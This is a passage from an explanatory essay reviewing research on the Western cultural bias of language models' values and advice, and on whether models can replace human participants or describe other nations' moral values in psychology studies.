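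How a researcher gets answers from a model can matter even more than the wording. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models and measured the average squared gap between their answers and people's. Western countries differ from one another by 0.009 to 0.024 on this measure, and Germany differs from Iran by 0.069. When a model from the French company Mistral reasoned before answering and Libovický averaged many varied responses, its gap from the United States was 0.022, about what he would find for another Western country. When he made it always choose the most probable next word, the gap was 0.188, far larger than any between the countries he compared. Libovický recommends averaging dozens of varied responses, and Atari's team used 1,000 per question.

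But Libovický also found that a model can match people's average answers without matching the links between those answers. Somebody who wants religion to play a larger part in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these links in people with the links across repeated runs of a model. The distance between any two human populations was at most 0.95, but for the Mistral model it was 1.62, in the same set-up that matched American averages so well. The MFQ-2 study had shown that nations differ in how their values fit together as well as in their averages, but the main correlation in *Which Humans?* uses only averages.

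### Newer models

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. In an interview for IT Brief's *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026), Atari said that his team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions translated into Spanish, and that the results were largely the same. The article gives no figures. Spanish is also a fairly easy test compared with Hausa or Pashto, because it is a European language with a great deal of text online.

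In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (all since superseded), by asking them for advice. Each received ten personal dilemmas, about matters such as an arranged marriage or ageing parents, from users in ten countries. Some prompts were in English and some in the local language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with each country's answers to a related question in the World Values Survey.

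On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was similar for GPT-5.4 (0.92) and Claude (0.89) and smaller for Gemini (0.46). Nigeria had the largest gap, at 1.85. The advice favored individual choice most strongly on marriage and women's careers, but it was slightly more deferential than the survey answers when a user wanted to challenge a manager.

Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points *less* individualist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as hierarchical and group-minded. This may be right, but the scoring also makes a reversal likely. Japan's survey score is the maximum of 5 on both divorce and religion, and these two questions serve as the standard for four of the ten dilemmas. On those four, the advice could only match the survey score or fall below it. The reversal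 remained when Jeripity Venkata excluded the dilemmas about marriage and gender, but that check still included two of the four. The advice differed surprisingly little, averaging about 3.9 for Nigerians and 3.7 for the Japanese, so nearly all of the contrast between the two countries comes from their survey scores.

The dilemmas also favour individualist advice. In one, a newly married user says they do not want to give up their career, but their husband and both families expect them to stop working. A sympathetic friend in Lagos might well support them, regardless of how the average Nigerian answers a survey. The study therefore measures the gap between the models' advice and local opinion less reliably than it shows that the advice is rather similar around the world. The advice still varied, averaging 3.0 for Indians and 4.2 for Germans.

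Language also affected the advice, but its effect varied by model. With the user's country held constant, Claude's advice was more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was more individualist, and GPT-5.4's showed no clear difference. So Atari's result for Spanish may not hold for every model.

### Remedies

Atari told IT Brief that people who work on AI should "be allergic to the term human" and say which population a model resembles. *Which Humans?* also calls on companies to draw their training text, and the people who label it and rate the models' replies, from more of the world. Atari and his co-authors doubt that larger models alone will fix the bias, since the added training text would still be mostly Western. They cite research in which multilingual models reflected Western norms even when answering in other languages. They are also wary of adding diversity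 after training, because "diversity" may suggest race in one country and the divide between city and countryside in another.

Making a model less WEIRD can have drawbacks, however. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave five models questions from the World Values Survey and had language models judge whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters, from Asia, the Arab world and Africa. GPT-3.5's answers were the closest to those of WEIRD countries. BLOOM, a model built to be multilingual, and Qwen, a Chinese model, were less WEIRD and gave more culturally varied answers, but they were 2% to 4% more likely to give an answer judged a violation, especially on gender and equality. Some models agreed, for instance, that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

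That difference is small, and agreeing with an ugly statement in a survey does not itself violate anybody's rights. With only five models, it is also hard to tell whether cultural leaning was the cause, because BLOOM and GPT-3.5 differ in many other ways, including how hard their developers worked to stop them saying offensive things. Still, Zhou and colleagues identify a difficulty for Atari's programme. A model that matched Iranian opinion perfectly would also reproduce the possessiveness towards women that Qeirat can involve, and *Which Humans?* offers no rule for deciding which local values a model should adopt.

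## Language models as sources on other people

In *Which Humans?*, Atari and his coauthors looked at the answers a GPT model gave when nobody told it whom to answer for. He later took up the separate question of how well such a model can describe what other people value. A model could answer a survey like an American and still describe Iranian opinion accurately. This accuracy matters to anyone who asks a chatbot about Egypt, and even more to psychologists, some of whom have hoped to run their studies on models instead of people.

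### The proposal to replace participants

Collecting a thousand responses from a language model is faster and cheaper than recruiting a thousand participants. In 2023 Igor Grossmann and colleagues wrote in *Science* about models as possible "surrogates" for participants, a proposal that Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tested in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. Also in 2023, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two colleagues found that GPT-3.5's moral judgments correlated strongly with people's, and asked in the title of their paper whether language models could replace human participants. They acknowledged that models might represent some populations badly and miss much of the variety in human answers.

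Atari was among the psychologists who thought this far too hopeful. In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) used the term "GPTology" for the hasty and unjustified use of language models as replacements for participants or as a ready-made tool for analysing any text. They compared it with the early days of brain scanning, when careless statistics produced many meaningless results. In 2009 one team demonstrated the problem by scanning a dead salmon and finding apparently significant brain activity.

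### Too little variety

Psychologists usually want to know how people differ, so a stand-in for a sample has to differ too. The usual way to get variety from a model is to ask it the same question many times. The program gives each possible next word a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(word *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / [exp(*z*₁ / *T*) + exp(*z*₂ / *T*) + … + exp(*z*ₙ / *T*)]

Here *T* is a setting called temperature. When it is near zero, the program almost always picks the word with the highest score, and higher settings spread its choices more widely. Suppose the only possible answers are "4", with a score of 2, and "3", with a score of 0. The program answers "4" about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 73% of the time at a temperature of 2. Neither figure estimates how many people would answer "4". Abdurahman and colleagues compare the procedure to asking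 one participant the same question repeatedly.

They gave GPT-3.5 the MFQ-2, Atari's revised moral questionnaire, 1,000 times and compared the results with the answers from people in 19 nations in the original MFQ-2 study. The human answers had between 43 and 121 times the variance of the model's, depending on the moral foundation, even though the team had chosen settings that made the model as variable as possible. Mixing 19 nations adds some variance to the human answers, but far too little to explain these ratios. Questionnaires on personality, thinking style and authoritarianism gave the same result.

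The correlations between the six moral foundations were also quite different in the model's answers than in people's. This is not very surprising, because such correlations come from differences between people, and repeated runs of one model don't contain those differences.

Park and colleagues had found the problem in a more extreme form. They ran 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, on GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times each. They had to drop six because the model gave the same answer to a central question in at least 99% of runs. It chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 in all 1,040 runs, and described itself as maximally conservative in 99.6% of 1,030 runs. In the other eight studies, the model reproduced three of the original findings and the human volunteers in Many Labs 2 had reproduced four, a trivial difference. But the model's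 results matched the volunteers' in only three of the eight, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to replace volunteers with a model.

### Models as readers of text

The other half of GPTology concerns coding, the work of labelling texts by what they express. Abdurahman and colleagues gave ChatGPT 2,983 social media posts, asked which moral values each one expressed, if any, and compared its labels with those of trained people. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of its labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that it finds):

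F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method that is right half the time but finds only a quarter of what it should scores 0.33. A perfect one scores 1.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT with instructions only | 0.22 |
| LIWC, a program that counts words from lists | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT with a few examples in the prompt | 0.32 |
| BERT, a much smaller model, after training on labelled posts | 0.48 |
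| ChatGPT after training on the same posts | 0.53 |

All these scores are modest, partly because people disagree about the moral content of short posts. ChatGPT has the best one, so the test is evidence against using a large model without adapting it to the task, but only weak evidence against large models in general. When given only instructions, ChatGPT was more than ten times as likely as the human coders to call a post moral. Listing the definitions of the moral values in a different order made it 56% less likely to find care in a post and 164% more likely to find purity. It also agreed more with individualist coders than with collectivist ones, which is another instance of the WEIRD problem that researchers might overlook.

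The team also compared ChatGPT with contextualized construct representation, the method that measures values in texts using questionnaire statements. Both methods were used to infer people's questionnaire scores from their essays. ChatGPT did much worse when it estimated a score directly, but about equally well when it predicted the answer to each statement separately. Atari and two of his coauthors had invented contextualized construct representation, so the result in which ChatGPT matched it deserves as much attention as the one in which ChatGPT did worse.

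Abdurahman and colleagues accept a fair range of uses, despite the mocking name they gave the practice. Researchers can have models code texts if they first check the labels against a sample coded by people. Models are especially useful for new concepts and little-studied populations, where nobody has labelled enough text to train a smaller program. They may also become useful simulators once researchers have validated them, and their behaviour is worth studying for its own sake. For work that others must be able to repeat, the team favours models that anyone can download and keep, because companies alter and retire the others. A small downloadable LLaMA model scored 0.23 on the coding task, as good as ChatGPT when it was given only instructions.

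### Moral stereotyping

Even a model that always gives the same answer might get a country's average right, so Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari tested this in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*. According to PsyPost, they had questionnaire answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, which they weighted to match each country's population by age and sex. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and other OpenAI versions how the average person in each country would rate the questionnaire's statements from 1 to 5. They asked each question ten times, which produced 103,680 responses. They ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMA models and Google's Gemini Pro.

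The models in the study were estimating other people's answers, and a model can get those wrong whatever it would answer for itself. People who cite the study can easily mistake these estimates for the models' own answers. *Made-in-China, Thinking in America* (2025), a paper on the values of Chinese models, cites it as showing that GPT models respond to the MFQ-2 more like Western participants.

The team measured the overall error for a country by Euclidean distance, which extends the ordinary distance between two points on a map to six dimensions, one for each foundation. For country *c*,

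distance(*c*) = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₆ − *h*₆)²]

where *m* is the model's estimate for a foundation and *h* is the average human score. An invented country shows how it works.

| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Model | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Difference | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.8 |

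The squared differences add up to 1.00, so the distance is 1. Purity alone accounts for 0.64 of that total, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. Squaring also removes the signs, so the distance would still be 1 if the model had erred by the same amounts in the opposite directions. The researchers therefore had to look at the separate differences to see who appeared more or less moral.

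The distances were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models tended to overestimate moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were also smaller for Western countries. A map from the paper, included in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), shows this for GPT-4o's estimates of overall moral concern.

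According to the preprint abstract of *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, care was the clearest example of a value that the models overestimated, and purity was the clearest example of one they underestimated. PsyPost's report on the published paper says the models overestimated care and authority for Western nations and underestimated equality and purity for most nations, especially less Western ones.

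The team then tested whether using English had caused the underestimates. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of the non-Western populations. Including Urdu made this a harder test than the Spanish one in *Which Humans?*.

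In another check, the researchers replaced moral foundations theory with a rival theory, morality as cooperation, which traces morality to seven kinds of cooperation, including helping family, returning favours and being brave. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, they again found large errors for non-Western countries. This check is probably the more valuable of the two, because the list of moral foundations seems to depend heavily on who writes the questions.

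Atari also told PsyPost that models may estimate values more accurately where the press is freer, as in the Netherlands and Sweden. Qi and colleagues had found something similar for internet freedom. But the Netherlands and Sweden are also rich and Western, and it is hard to separate these explanations by comparing a few dozen countries.

### Interpreting the errors

This pattern could result from a lack of information about individual countries rather than the bias against non-Western morality that the word "stereotyping" suggests. Suppose a model gave every country a purity score of 3.4. Egyptians averaged 4.19 in the original MFQ-2 study and the Irish 2.51, so the model would underestimate Egypt's score by 0.79 and overestimate Ireland's by 0.89. Less WEIRD populations also scored higher on the other foundations, so a model that gave every country similar scores would seem to favor the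 West over everyone else.

This can't be the whole explanation, since the models also underestimate equality and purity for most countries. Still, a model that gave everyone similar scores would be shrinking real differences, which people usually exaggerate. For example, Americans who guess how a typical liberal or conservative would fill in a moral questionnaire tend to get the direction of the difference right but overestimate its size.

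The problem of measurement invariance that spoiled Atari's comparison of Iranians with Americans also arises here. Moroccans, for instance, may agree with statements more readily than Canadians do. This hardly matters if the study's conclusion is only about how well the models predict ratings, which is what the researchers asked them to do. A habit of agreeing affects ratings, so a model that misses it has predicted badly.

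But Zewail went further, saying in UMass Amherst's announcement that the models portray less WEIRD nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are". Supporting that claim about moral concern itself requires scores that mean the same thing in every country. Weighting corrects the mix of ages and sexes, and translation changes the language, but neither shows that a rating has the same meaning in two countries. The second theory adds new questions that could have the same problem. The MFQ-2's own invariance test covered only 19 nations, so it left out at least 29 of the 48, and purity, the value that the models underestimated most clearly, was the only foundation that failed. It is safer to say that the models mispredicted people's answers than that they were wrong about how moral people are.

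The participants answered online, so they were probably more WEIRD than other people in their countries, as in the original MFQ-2 study. Here this may well count against the authors' conclusion, because the models' estimates for a country like Nigeria could be even further off for the population as a whole.

Age is a more serious limitation. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are all old, and the size of their errors is a poor guide to how accurate today's chatbots are. Atari has said that newer models give much the same results as GPT-3.5 in the *Which Humans?* analysis, but that analysis was of the models' own answers rather than their descriptions of other people. A newer model might still give Western answers itself but describe Moroccans much more accurately. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) also used moral questionnaires and independently reached a similar conclusion,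 that the models were fluent but failed to represent the moral frameworks of different cultures.

### The case for simulated answers

Dillion and Gray have since answered their critics in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They accept that asking a model the same question repeatedly produces too little variety. If 60% of a population would answer "agree" and 40% "disagree", a model asked for its own answer may say "agree" every time. They suggest that researchers have been asking the wrong question, and can instead ask the model what share of people would choose each option, or what the average and spread of answers would be.

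Dillion and colleagues tested this on two datasets. The first contained 727 Americans' ratings of 144 short moral scenarios, half of them newly reworded so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. The second was an international survey on family and gender roles, with 38 questions and large national samples from 32 countries. The organisers released the survey data in August 2025, after GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, the models tested on it, had finished training. In both datasets, asking directly for shares or spreads recovered the range of human answers better than the usual methods did.

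Dillion and colleagues also object, reasonably, that some of the tests that models fail contain sentences that confuse people too. Another team had reported that small changes of wording disrupted the models' moral judgments, but one of its reworded scenarios was about someone who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". When scenarios were clear to human readers, the models matched human judgments better.

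This answers the objection about variety well, but the one about culture much less. Most of the 32 countries are European, South Africa is the only African one, and Israel is the only one in the Middle East, so the survey barely covers the two regions where Zewail's team found the largest errors. The models also estimated their own errors poorly, although they predicted fairly well how much people would disagree with one another. A researcher who relied on them for Egypt might get plausible percentages with no warning that they were wrong.

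*Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, which covers 125 countries, suggests another reason for care. The accuracy of the models' predictions depended almost entirely on one number that the researchers supplied in the prompt. The models apparently extrapolated from that number and contained little information about each country. They may still be useful for estimating one survey result from another, but this requires a good first survey.

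The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Abdurahman and colleagues accept simulation once researchers have validated it, and Dillion and colleagues treat a model as a tool for estimating how people's judgments vary. They differ mainly over how much checking against real people a simulation needs. Dillion and colleagues' approach seems promising for American opinion on everyday moral questions, where there is plenty of data to check against. Simulation would save the most work for the populations that psychologists have studied least, but researchers have little data on them to check it against.

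### Atari's advice

In May 2026, Atari told PsyPost that people should not "assume AI is an objective observer" and should take ChatGPT's claims about what Egyptians, Turks or Argentines value "with a grain of salt." He was particularly concerned about charged subjects such as abortion, religion and military uses of AI. Zewail said that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models.

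PsyPost gives the example of a mental health chatbot that advises people to put their own boundaries ahead of loyalty to family, which may be poor advice for someone in East Asia. Atari, Seker and Zewail discuss this kind of difficulty in a 2025 book chapter, *Is Empathic AI Possible?* They write that developers of "empathic" AI often assume that human empathy has one correct form and that building it into a machine is an engineering problem. They argue that empathy takes several forms and depends on which groups people belong to. They do not answer the title's question with a yes or a no, and would rather developers asked what kind of empathy they want and for whom, and made systems that take account of culture and context.

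That recommendation is hard to follow. To adjust its sympathy to a Moroccan user's culture, a chatbot needs an accurate idea of what Moroccans value, but the models in Zewail's study underestimated moral concern in Morocco and other countries. Even an accurate national average would be a poor guide to one person, so the chatbot would often do better to ask the user.
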